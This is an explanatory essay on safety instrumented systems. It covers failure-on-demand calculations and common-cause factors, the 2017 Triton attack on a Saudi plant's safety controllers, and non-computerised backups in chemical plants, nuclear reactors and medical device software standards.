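A failed shutdown valve looks like a working one until someone tests it or the plant needs it. Engineers therefore measure a shutdown system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, averaged over the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend this measure for systems that are independent of the ordinary controls and needed less than once a year.

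The calculation starts with λ, the rate of dangerous failures that only a test or an emergency would reveal. Suppose λ is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years, and staff test the equipment once a year. The interval T is then 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the equipment is known to work. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance rises in an almost straight line from zero to λT, so its average is half of that:

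one channel: λT/2 = 0.0175/2 ≈ 8.8×10⁻³

Here, a channel is one complete set of equipment that can do the job. The chance that it will not work in an emergency is about 1 in 114. This means it provides no protection for an average of 77 hours a year, and nobody knows when those hours occur.

If two channels can each stop the danger and they fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is (λt)². The average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or about 1.0×10⁻⁴. This is a little worse than the square of the figure for one channel, because the chance of having failed peaks in both channels at the same time, just before the tests.

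The usual model assumes that a fixed share of failures, β, has a common cause, such as a bad batch of valves or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. It treats these failures as one more component, with a failure rate of βλ, that can defeat the whole arrangement. If β is 5%:

two channels: (λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 1.0×10⁻⁴ + 4.4×10⁻⁴ ≈ 5.4×10⁻⁴

(The exact formula has a slightly smaller first term, because it counts 5% of the failures in the second term instead.) The second channel makes the protection about 16 times more reliable. Without common causes, the improvement would be about 86 times. Common causes account for four-fifths of the remaining probability of failure, and a third channel would reduce the total only to about 4.4×10⁻⁴.

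Standards also limit how reliable engineers may assume the ordinary controls are. Kenexis explains that under IEC 61511, engineers can't claim a control loop fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years, unless the loop meets the safety standard. If the petrol tank's control loop fails that often, one safety channel reduces overfilling to about once in 1,300 years, and two reduce it to about once in 21,000. These figures are for a single tank. A company with several hundred tanks, each with one channel, would expect an overfill every few years.

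### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, usually shortened to SIL. For functions needed less than once a year, the levels correspond to these probabilities:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
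| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The single channel just reaches SIL 2 by calculation, and the pair reaches SIL 3. An ordinary control system can also have protective functions. The control system on a fired heater may turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow through the tubes drops, which avoids a full shutdown and a slow restart. IEC 61511 lets engineers credit such a function with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most, but HSE gives no such credit.

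A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain, from sensor to valve, and the failure probabilities of its parts add up. Suppose the petrol tank has two sensors and two shutdown valves, each pair with a failure probability of 5.4×10⁻⁴, and a logic solver with a probability of 1×10⁻⁴. Each pair and the logic solver would meet SIL 3 alone, but together they come to about 1.2×10⁻³, which is SIL 2. A better logic solver would barely lower the total, because most of it comes from the sensors and valves.

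The results also depend heavily on β, which designers have often taken from expert judgement or nuclear data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, checked the usual values by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested raising β from an industry handbook's 5% to 12% for shutdown valves, from 7% to 15% for gas detectors, and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment. Even so, the higher values suggest that many earlier calculations were too optimistic.

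The time between tests has a similarly large effect. The table uses the same failure rate throughout.

| Assumption | One channel | Two channels |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests, β of 5% | 8.8×10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 5.4×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
| Yearly tests, β of 12% | 8.8×10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 1.2×10⁻³ (SIL 2) |
| Tests every four years, β of 5% | 3.5×10⁻² (SIL 1) | 3.4×10⁻³ (SIL 2) |

Four years is a realistic interval between full tests of a shutdown valve. Marszal describes a refinery whose consultants had assumed a full test of each valve every six months, although the plant could test them only when it stopped, once every four years. Fortunately, the refinery had two valves in series and could meet its target with a test every four years. Another refinery bought expensive equipment to test valves by closing them slightly during operation. The operators refused to let it move valves on a running plant, so it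 sat unused on the loading dock.

Repairs can reduce protection more than hidden faults do. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, each of two channels has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a repair takes a month. If staff disconnect both channels during the repair while the plant keeps running, repairs add 1.5×10⁻³ to the probability of failure on demand, while hidden independent failures add only 2.6×10⁻⁵. Leaving the working channel connected removes most of the difference.

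A plant can't easily check these numbers against its own experience. At the failure rate used here, a valve would pass about 56 yearly tests before its first failure, and even twenty-five such valves would produce only about one failure every two years. The formulas also cover only failures that occur randomly at a steady rate, which programming errors don't, so the calculation alone isn't enough to claim a SIL. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 also set rules for how engineers develop the software and how many hardware faults the equipment must tolerate. Marszal writes on Kenexis that the rules exist because the standards committee doesn't trust engineers to do the calculation properly.

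### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders put malicious software known as Triton or Trisis into the shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex models, which have three processors that check one another. OT Security Notes (2026) calls Triton the first known malware designed to attack safety systems.

The plant had a separate safety system, as IEC 61511 requires, but it was connected to the plant's operations network. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* describes this as contrary to best practice. Anyone who controlled the right computer elsewhere in the plant could communicate with the shutdown controllers through this connection.

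Each controller also had a physical key switch. With the key at "Run", the controller was supposed to refuse changes to its program. With the key at "Program", staff could send it changes from the control room. Turning the key meant a ten-minute walk, according to Darknet Diaries, and someone had left six controllers at "Program". Writing on Kenexis, Marszal describes the same temptation to leave the switch at "Program" when flipping it can mean an hour's drive through fields where the gas is poisonous.

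The plant shut down in June 2017, and staff blamed a mechanical fault. In August, several safety controllers tripped and the plant stopped again. This time, according to an article reposted by InfoSec News, the owners called in investigators, who found the malware. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, reported that the controllers had gone to their safe state because their processors found a mismatch when they compared program code. The check was intended to catch faults, but it exposed a mistake the intruders had made. Nobody was hurt. Mandiant thought the intruders were probably preparing to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

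In 2019 the security company FireEye reported the group behind the malware at a second industrial site, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute in Moscow, which it linked to the malware. In March 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees. Prosecutors said that the malware had caused both shutdowns, and accused the employee of later trying to hack an American company that ran similar plants.

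The safety system at the Saudi plant was independent in the sense that the formulas use, since a worn valve or a crashed program in the ordinary control system would not have disabled it. But λ describes wear and chance, so calculations based on it don't account for a person who alters the program in all the controllers. The attack showed that the system did not meet Anderson's first condition, that a protective mechanism be tamper-proof.

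The key switch might have prevented the attack if someone had turned it back. Schneider advised its customers to leave the key at "Program" only while changing a controller, to take the key out, and to isolate the safety network from the rest of the plant. But according to a US government analysis, the malware, once installed, would have let the intruders keep their access even with the key at "Run". Although the switch was physical, it worked only if the controller's software acted on its position, much as the MacBook's standby signal worked only if the image sensor responded to it.

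IEC 61511 already requires that the failure of a connected programming computer not affect the safety functions, and says that this may mean disconnecting the computer in normal operation. Marszal says that plants disregard this all the time, though the makers of some certified controllers allow a permanent connection.

It is unclear how widely the attack could be repeated. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems* warns that intruders could do the same to any make of safety system. But every plant's shutdown logic is different, so intruders would need detailed knowledge of each one to cause a particular accident.

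### Safeguards beyond electronic reach

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which predates the attack, added a requirement to assess the security weaknesses of safety systems, as Cusimano and Gale (2018) explain in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*. One way to meet it is to protect the network better. Another is to assume that the protection will fail and find out what an intruder could then do to the plant.

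Marszal helped to develop a method for this, the security PHA review, and Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, devote a book to it. A PHA, or process hazard analysis, is a study that most hazardous plants already have. It lists the ways in which an accident could start and the safeguards against each. The review goes through the list again with security in mind, in steps that ISA (2016), the International Society of Automation, sets out:

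1. Could someone start this accident electronically? If not, the reviewers go on to the next one. A worker opening the wrong hand valve is an example.
2. Could someone disable every safeguard electronically? Control loops, safety instrumented systems and alarms that operators respond to all count as reachable. Relief valves and other purely mechanical devices don't. If even one safeguard is out of reach, the reviewers go on.
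3. If the cause and all the safeguards are reachable, how bad would the accident be? The answer determines how much security the system needs, or whether the plant should add a safeguard that no network reaches.

| Possible accident | Can someone start it electronically? | Safeguards | Is one of them out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The petrol tank overfills | Yes, by opening the control valve | Level trip, alarm | No, so the plant should consider adding one |
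| A steam turbine runs too fast | Yes, by opening the steam valve | Electronic trip, mechanical overspeed trip | Yes, the mechanical trip |
| A worker drains a vessel through the wrong hand valve | No | Alarm | The question doesn't arise |

The mechanical overspeed trip in the second row is an old device in which a spring holds a bolt inside the turbine's shaft. Above a certain speed, the bolt's tendency to fly outwards overcomes the spring, and the bolt strikes a lever that releases the steam valve. The trip has no electrical connection, so changing the turbine's program can't disable it.

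In *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, Marszal suggests several safeguards for a pump that could burst a pipe. The plant can install piping that withstands more pressure than the pump can produce. It can add a relief valve that sends liquid back to the pump's inlet, or an overload relay that cuts off the motor when its current is abnormal. It can also duplicate the safety system's trip in analogue electronics. A pressure sensor sends a current that rises with the pressure, and a relay cuts power to the shutdown valve when that current reaches a set level. This circuit does the same job as the safety controller but has no program that someone could change. Plants that replaced such circuits with computers therefore have a reason to reinstall a few alongside the computers.

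Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, applies similar reasoning to whole utilities. Its *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. A team first identifies the worst things that could happen to the organisation, which Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2023) call consequence prioritization in *CCE Phase 1-4 Reference Document*. The team then studies which systems those events depend on, works out how an attacker might cause them, and looks for ways to prevent them. In *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), the laboratory promises engineering solutions, "not just cyber controls".

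Dale Peterson, a specialist in industrial security, liked much of the method but thought it didn't follow its own premise far enough. If attackers will get in whatever the defenders do, the priority should be to limit the damage, and in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021) was disappointed that this was not the method's main purpose. Marszal's review is narrower but follows the premise more closely, because its only purpose is to identify what would still work after the network was compromised.

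The review's weakness is that it requires only one safeguard that an intruder can't reach. Suppose a vessel's control loop fails once in 11 years, its electronic trip fails on one demand in 1,000, and its relief valve fails on one demand in 100. If these failures are independent, ordinary faults would burst the vessel about once in a million years. An intruder who controls both the loop and the trip can create the demand at will, leaving only the relief valve, so each attempt has one chance in 100 of bursting the vessel. The relief valve may also be too small for the accident. Engineers size it for particular events, and an intruder might cause several at once that the original study considered only separately.

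Mechanical safeguards can also fail together. Hauge and colleagues suggested a common-cause factor (β) of 11% for relief valves, about the same as for shutdown valves. IEC 61511 warns that deposits can plug both sensors and relief valves. Stronger piping avoids most of these problems because it has no moving parts, but it can corrode, and inspectors have to find the thin spots before pressure from the pump bursts the pipe.

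## Nuclear reactors and backup systems without computers

A chemical plant can choose whether to put an analogue trip beside its safety computer, but nuclear regulators have debated since the early 1990s whether to require a similar backup. In Britain, designers of new reactors have added backup systems without computers. American guidance also calls for protection against shared software errors but allows several ways of providing it.

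The protection system of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, resembles an industrial shutdown system. Typically, four sets of sensors and logic, called divisions, monitor the reactor, and if any two detect danger, the system cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods drop, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, about 6% of full power at first, so the protection system must also start the cooling.

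Suppose a reactor needs to trip about once a year, and the regulator wants it to fail to trip less than once in ten million years. The protection must then fail on fewer than one demand in ten million. The case for a backup without computers starts from the difficulty of showing that any computer system is that reliable:

1. A software error is systematic, so four divisions running the same program can all fail on the same demand.
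2. Testing can't show that a complex program fails as rarely as a reactor requires.
3. Two separately written programs tend to fail on the same demands, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure probabilities.
4. A very simple system may contain no design errors at all, and engineers can multiply the chance that it does contain one by the complex system's failure probability.
5. A complex computer system should therefore have a very simple backup, preferably based on a different technology.

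### What testing can show

A program with an error fails whenever it receives certain inputs. Nobody knows which emergencies will produce those inputs, so engineers can still give the program a probability of failure on demand, p. If testers simulate n emergencies of the kind the reactor might face, a program with failure probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling them all correctly. To be 99% confident that the true probability of failure is below p, the testers must run enough tests without a failure to bring that chance down to 1%, which takes about 4.6/p tests.

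| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests needed, all without failure | Time needed at ten minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 32 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 320 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 88 years |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 46 million | 880 years |

Several simulators can share the tests, but the tests must resemble real emergencies, in the proportions in which they occur, and the testers must know the correct response to each. If a test reveals an error and the programmers correct it, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count of tests starts again.

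Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for the most critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Using several different programs does not avoid the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

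Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If the only evidence is that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. Evidence from careful development, earlier products and mathematical proof can justify more confidence than testing alone, but they did not think it could support a claim several powers of ten stronger.

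Their argument applies to extreme claims. A few thousand realistic tests are feasible, so testing can support a claim that a computer-based protection system fails only once in 1,000 demands, or with much more effort perhaps once in 10,000. Two such systems would meet the target of one in ten million if they failed independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, and John Knight tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without working together. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version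 only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 130 such cases. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the students made equivalent mistakes in the geometry, for example in comparing angles.

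Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained mathematically how this could happen even if the programmers had no contact. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, because all their failures fall within the same 1%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one in a million.

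Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at UCLA, who had promoted the use of several program versions, argued that the students in the experiment had followed too loose a procedure and that proper industrial testing would have removed many of the errors. The UCLA group had found few shared faults in its own experiment with six programming languages. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless.

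Their data support both parts of that reply. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. Three randomly chosen programs deciding by majority vote would have failed on about 37, or 19 times fewer. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed on only about one. The students' programs can't be used to estimate how strongly failures in two professional reactor systems would be linked, but they show that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities.

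### A backup that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities that avoids this problem. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), considers a complex system with a very simple backup. They ask how likely the backup is to be perfect, meaning that no design error could make it fail when needed.

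1. If the backup is perfect, it handles every demand, including those on which the complex system fails.
2. If the backup is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex system does.
3. Both systems therefore fail together no more often than the complex system's failure probability multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect.

For example, suppose the computers fail on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 100 that the backup contains a dangerous design error. The two then fail together on at most one demand in a million. The probabilities can be multiplied even if some demands are harder to handle than others, because whether the backup contains an error doesn't depend on which demand comes next.

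Multiplying the two numbers requires confidence in both, and the same mistake could make both too optimistic. For instance, the designers of both systems might rely on the same wrong calculation of how quickly the fuel overheats. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for this doubt. If there is one chance in 100,000 that a shared mistake defeats both systems, the limit rises from one in a million to 11 in a million.

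The result also covers only design errors, so engineers must add the probability of random failures, using formulas like those for process plants. The hardest number to justify is the one chance in 100 that the backup is imperfect. It is a judgement supported by inspection, proof and experience of similar systems, and nobody can measure it by testing one backup. The backup must also be simple, because few people would believe a complex system had a 99% chance of being perfect.

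This argument does not require hardware. It might allow a very short program that someone had proved correct, and it might rule out a hardwired system with hundreds of complicated functions. Hardwiring still helps because it encourages designers to keep the functions few and removes the processor, operating system and programming tools that two computer systems might share.

### The reactors at Hinkley Point C

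Hinkley Point C in Somerset will have two European Pressurised Reactors (EPRs). EDF and AREVA, the French companies that developed the design, submitted it for British assessment between 2008 and 2012. In a review of its own influence on the project, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) explains that the original control and safety systems were all software-based. They used two technologies originally developed by the same company, which made it more likely that both contained the same errors. The systems were also complex and highly connected, so a fault in one might have affected another.

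The regulator suggested a hardwired backup as a possible solution. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) lists the changes that resolved its main concerns about the architecture:

- EDF and AREVA claimed less reliability for the computer-based systems.
- They added a Non-Computerised Safety System.
- The main protection system can send data over the network to less important systems but can't receive any from them.
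- Operators have displays and manual controls built to the highest safety class.

Lowering the reliability claimed for the same computers means the rest of the plant must contribute more, because the safety case can no longer rely on software to meet a target that nobody could demonstrate. The computers still needed thorough checking, and ONR asked for statistical tests, analysis of the program code, and checks on the compiler, the tool that translates the code into instructions for the processor.

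EDF and AREVA also had to show that the new system was really different from the computers. Their proposals included diverse circuits to process the sensor signals and diverse versions of the modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. These modules decide which command has priority when several systems can command the same valve. If every command passed through one design of module, an error in that design could block both the backup and the computers.

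One of the two computer platforms was also becoming obsolete before construction had begun, so EDF and AREVA had to revise the safety case to cover a newer version.

### Finland, France and the cost of the change

The British, Finnish and French regulators had all found the same weakness, and in 2009 they issued a joint statement asking for improvements, though they accepted different solutions.

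| Reactor | Solution |
|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | A hardwired backup |
| Flamanville 3, France | Some safety functions duplicated between the two existing computer systems |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | A hardwired backup |

The Finnish design already included its backup at the time of the British assessment, and ONR took this as a sign that the effort was not disproportionate. Flamanville was further along in its design. ONR describes the French solution as achieving a similar outcome, but that solution leaves the plant's protection dependent on two software systems with a common origin. By Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning, multiplying the failure probabilities of these two systems is harder to justify than multiplying those of a software system and a simple hardwired backup.

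ONR says that the Hinkley design gives assurance that common-cause failures are "eliminated". This is too strong, since a shared mistake in the requirements could affect systems built with different technologies. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the plant can now be shown to have the high reliability it needs. The regulator also points out that an attacker who takes over the computers can't reprogram the hardwired system. This benefit has become more important since the assessment. ONR considers it reason enough to have a hardwired system, and thinks such a system could save money over the station's life because the computers need less elaborate protection from intruders.

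The cost of the backup is not public. In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF-controlled company building the station, announced further delays and higher costs. It said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. When ONR asked which changes mattered most, the company named several, among them the limits on how much reliability it could claim for software.

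The backup took a great deal of work to design, test and approve, and it needed space and cooling. Changes to the ventilation added to these demands. The number of protection system cabinets rose from 18 to 36, two of the four buildings that house safety equipment gained a floor, and the ventilation got a non-computerised control system. But ONR estimates that the changes to control systems and ventilation together added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works.

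Under British law, a company can refuse a safety improvement if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR accepts that the work proved harder than EDF and AREVA had expected, but says the companies never claimed that the cost was grossly disproportionate, even as the costs became clearer. ONR was reviewing its own decisions, so it had an interest in finding them reasonable. The companies' failure to object is better evidence that the decisions were reasonable than ONR's verdict, though the companies may also have wanted to avoid reopening an approved design.

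### What American reviewers accept

American rules have required some diversity since 1971. A reactor must have two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, based on different design principles, and one of them must use control rods. The main guidance for digital protection systems is Branch Technical Position 7-19, which the NRC revised in May 2024. The agency's reviewers use it to decide what to look for, but applicants may propose other ways of meeting the regulations.

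The guidance puts into practice a policy that the NRC's commissioners approved in May 2023. An applicant must assess whether a shared design error could disable the digital system, and then show that the plant can prevent such a failure, cope with it, or treat it as a small enough risk. The applicant can use any of these approaches, or different ones for different parts of the system:

| Approach | What the reviewers look for |
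|---|---|
| Diversity within the digital system | Different portions can each do the job and share no vulnerable power supplies, memory or maintenance tools |
| Testing | The tests cover every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program |
| Another design technique | For example, a watchdog that doesn't depend on the system's software and puts the equipment in its safe state |
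| Diverse actuation | Another system, or an operator, can perform the same function or a different one that deals with the emergency |
| Accepting the failure | Analysis shows that radiation releases and damage to the plant would stay within set limits |
| Risk assessment | The failure adds very little to the risk of core damage or a large early release |

The testing option works only for very simple devices. Two sensors with 16-bit readings can produce about 4.3 billion combinations, which would take 50 days to test at 1,000 a second. A third sensor would raise that to almost 9,000 years, even without testing sequences of readings.

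Diverse actuation is the closest American equivalent to the Hinkley backup. The diverse system doesn't have to be hardwired, and it doesn't have to meet the standards for safety-related equipment if its quality is good enough for the job. Many plants already have separate equipment for an emergency in which the normal trip fails, and an applicant can rely on it if errors in the new software can't affect it. An operator can also perform the diverse action if there is enough time and the applicant has shown that people can do it reliably.

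Reviewers must consider unwanted actions as well as failures to act. If a software error starts only part of the emergency cooling while the display shows that all of it has started, the operators may take longer to find the problem than if nothing had started.

### The 2023 change of policy

The 2023 version of the policy added to the 1993 version the option of using risk assessment, including to justify not providing automatic diverse actuation. The NRC's reviewers may treat a shared failure as insignificant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million per year. The applicant must also show adequate safety margins and other layers of defence.

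The result depends on how likely the shared failure is. The simplest method assumes that the digital system always fails when needed. Suppose an emergency occurs once in 1,000 years, and without the digital system the operators and other equipment fail to prevent core damage one time in 100. The failure then adds one case of core damage in 100,000 years, ten times the threshold. If the applicant could show that the digital system would fail this way only one time in 100, the added risk would be a tenth of the threshold.

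The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American industry, asked for permission to use a best estimate of this probability where justified. NRC staff answered in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that there was not yet enough experience to quantify it with confidence. Reviewers may accept a cautious value below 1 if the applicant justifies it. The American option therefore uses probabilities to decide whether a backup is worth having, without requiring anyone to know how often the software fails, which is consistent with the limits Butler and Finelli described.

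If the shared failure poses a significant risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, the policy requires a diverse means of dealing with it.

### Do the manual controls have to be hardwired?

The 2023 policy calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that let operators start the most important safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core. These displays and controls must be independent of the digital system and unlikely to share its errors, but NRC staff state that they "do not have to be safety grade or hardwired".

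Some older standards that are part of plants' legal requirements call for certain manual controls to be of the same quality as the protection system. The 2023 policy doesn't remove that obligation, but the obligation doesn't require the controls to be hardwired. Applicants may propose something other than controls in the main control room if the plant would be equally safe.

The controls must still work when the computers fail. NRC staff give the example of connecting them downstream of any equipment that the shared error could affect. The obvious way is to run a wire from the button to the pump's circuit breaker, but a separate digital device of a different design could also be acceptable.

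In 1993 the NRC staff proposed that the controls "shall be hardwired". The commissioners considered this part of the proposal too prescriptive and approved it only as general guidance, to be applied case by case. The Nuclear Energy Institute quotes their reply in comments reproduced by the NRC.

The British and American approaches can lead to different equipment for the same reactor. Holtec, an American company, based its SMR-300 on a design meant to meet NRC requirements. The plant has a main safety system and a separate diverse actuation system. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of C&I* (2025) identified possible fundamental shortfalls in the overall architecture and the diverse system. For Britain, Holtec has committed to moving the diverse system to a platform without computers. ONR found Holtec's plans for resolving the shortfalls credible, but the company still has to carry them out and justify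 the result.

### The Rolls-Royce SMR

Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company, is developing a 470-megawatt reactor that would be assembled on site from parts made largely in factories. The company planned from an early stage to include a hardwired protection system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) compares the hardwired system with the computer-based one beside it.

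| | Computer-based protection system | Hardwired protection system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety class (1 is the highest) | 2 | 1 |
| Target probability of failure on demand | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Number of divisions | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency power | Three uninterruptible supplies | Four sets of batteries |

At Hinkley Point C, the computers have the higher safety class and a non-computerised system backs them up. Rolls-Royce SMR gives the higher class to the hardwired system instead. That system has simpler functions, so it is practical to build without programmable parts and easier to justify at the highest class. The computers will still sometimes act first, because they can shut the reactor down in a way that makes it easier to restart. This arrangement resembles Sha's Simplex architecture.

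If the accident disables one of the four hardwired divisions, maintenance staff are working on another, and a third fails at random, the fourth still works. Some of the equipment the divisions control has only three units, because the reactor has three cooling loops. The company therefore says staff won't maintain the relevant parts while the reactor is running.

ONR notes that the safety case multiplies the two systems' failure probabilities, which gives one failure in ten million demands. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to do this without strong evidence that the systems fail independently. If the hardwired system had one chance in 100 of containing a dangerous design error, Littlewood and Rushby's method would give an upper limit of one joint failure from such errors in 100,000 demands. The true rate could be far lower, but the company would need to demonstrate that.

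Much of that work remained to be done in 2024. The company plans to use different technologies from different manufacturers and, where practicable, to have the two systems respond to different measurements. Its first analysis of their diversity left out the sensors, the equipment that carries out the commands, the supporting services and the operators. The hardwired platform will also host a system for managing severe accidents, so a flaw in the platform might affect both protection against such an accident and the response to one. ONR said it would examine this.

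### Hardwiring as a defence against attack

Rolls-Royce SMR chose non-programmable hardware partly to make the system immune to cyber attack. ONR calls this use of the company's security method "an exemplar" and says it considerably reduces the risk that an attack would cause an unacceptable release of radiation. Unlike the shutdown controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant, the hardwired system is tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, at least against anyone without physical access to the cabinet.

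The circuit protects only the functions it performs. An intruder in the other computers might still trip the reactor needlessly or show the operators false readings. A separate monitoring system shows the hardwired system's condition in the control rooms. In a trial risk assessment, the company rated this monitoring system a low risk because it only monitors. ONR rejected that reasoning because the monitoring is key to supporting the protection. The company had also assumed, without a credible reason, that an attack could affect only one division of the computer-based system. It agreed to redo the assessment.

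In August 2025, Rolls-Royce SMR chose Curtiss-Wright's British nuclear business to supply the hardwired systems, according to EnergyTech's *UK-Based Curtiss-Wright to Supply Critical Safety Systems for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactors* (2025). Rolls-Royce SMR says the agreement covers a global fleet. Using a single design justifies spending more on checking it, but any error the checks miss will be in every reactor.

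The system has no operating record yet. ONR expected to complete its assessment of the whole reactor in December 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls Royce SMR gains justification* gives 2029 as the expected date of the final investment decision for the first British plant, at Wylfa in Wales. ONR has also made an observation about diversity among components, and the plan Rolls-Royce SMR (2026) wrote in response has mechanical engineering as its lead subject. Two different kinds of logic give little protection if both depend on identical valves or circuit breakers, and breakers can fail together, as they did at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983.

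## What the rules require in medicine and transport

Britain's nuclear regulator pressed for a backup without computers, but few safety rules in other industries go that far. Rules for medical devices, cars, trains, aircraft and rockets mostly specify how independent or reliable a safeguard must be and let the designer choose the technology. Those that do specify the technology tend to cover a single part, such as a car's parking brake.

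Many of the differences arise because the systems have different safe states. A radiotherapy machine can turn off its beam and a train can stop, but a car on a motorway needs its steering and an airliner needs its flight controls. A rocket that goes off course has no harmless state, so engineers protect the people below by destroying it or shutting down its engines.

### Medical software and the safeguard outside it

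IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, classifies software by the harm its failure could cause. Class A software can't injure anyone, class B can cause minor injuries, and class C can kill or seriously injure. The class determines what the manufacturer must document, which for class A is mainly the requirements, the system tests and the release. Class B adds the software's architecture and tests of its parts, and class C adds a detailed design.

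The standard doesn't require a safeguard outside the software, but if one makes a software failure less dangerous, the manufacturer can put the software in a lower class and do less paperwork.

The 2006 edition allowed a lower software class only for hardware safeguards. Team-NB's *EN 62304:2006* (2015), a set of answers from the association of European bodies that certify medical devices, explains that such a safeguard could lower the class by one level, from C to B or from B to A. Asked about a dangerous device with an independent protective system that contained some software, Team-NB answered that the control software stayed in class C because the protection was not "pure hardware", and that the protective system belonged in class C too. A doctor's review of the results couldn't lower the class either.

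The standard was changed in 2015. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) introduced what it calls a risk-based approach, and LDRA's *Ease the Heartache of Medical Device Software Certification*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, reproduces the new decision tree:

1. If a software failure can't lead to a hazardous situation, the software is in class A.
2. If it can, the manufacturer evaluates the safeguards outside the software. If they make the risk acceptable, the software is also in class A.
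3. If the risk is still unacceptable, the software is in class B or C, depending on how serious the injury could be.

Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* quotes the current text of IEC 62304, which refers to risk control measures "external to the software system". The text no longer mentions hardware, and a good enough safeguard can now lower software directly from class C to class A.

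Suppose a program controls the heater in a newborn baby's incubator and could cause fatal overheating.

| Safeguard | Effect on the program's class, 2006 wording | Effect since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| A thermal switch that cuts the heater's power | Can lower it from C to B | Can lower it to A if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| A second computer with its own sensor and switch | None | Can lower it |
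| A nurse who checks each setting before the heater starts | None | Can lower it, if tests show that nurses do this reliably |
| A limit check in the same software | None | None |

The last three rows follow examples from Johner Institute, a German consultancy for makers of medical devices. The institute accepts that a check within the same software can reduce the risk, but not that it can lower the class. Software that acts as a safeguard, including the software on the second computer, takes its class from the danger it controls. The manufacturer would therefore develop the incubator's short monitoring program to class C and could follow less strict rules for the longer control program, much as aircraft makers may do with a level A monitor.

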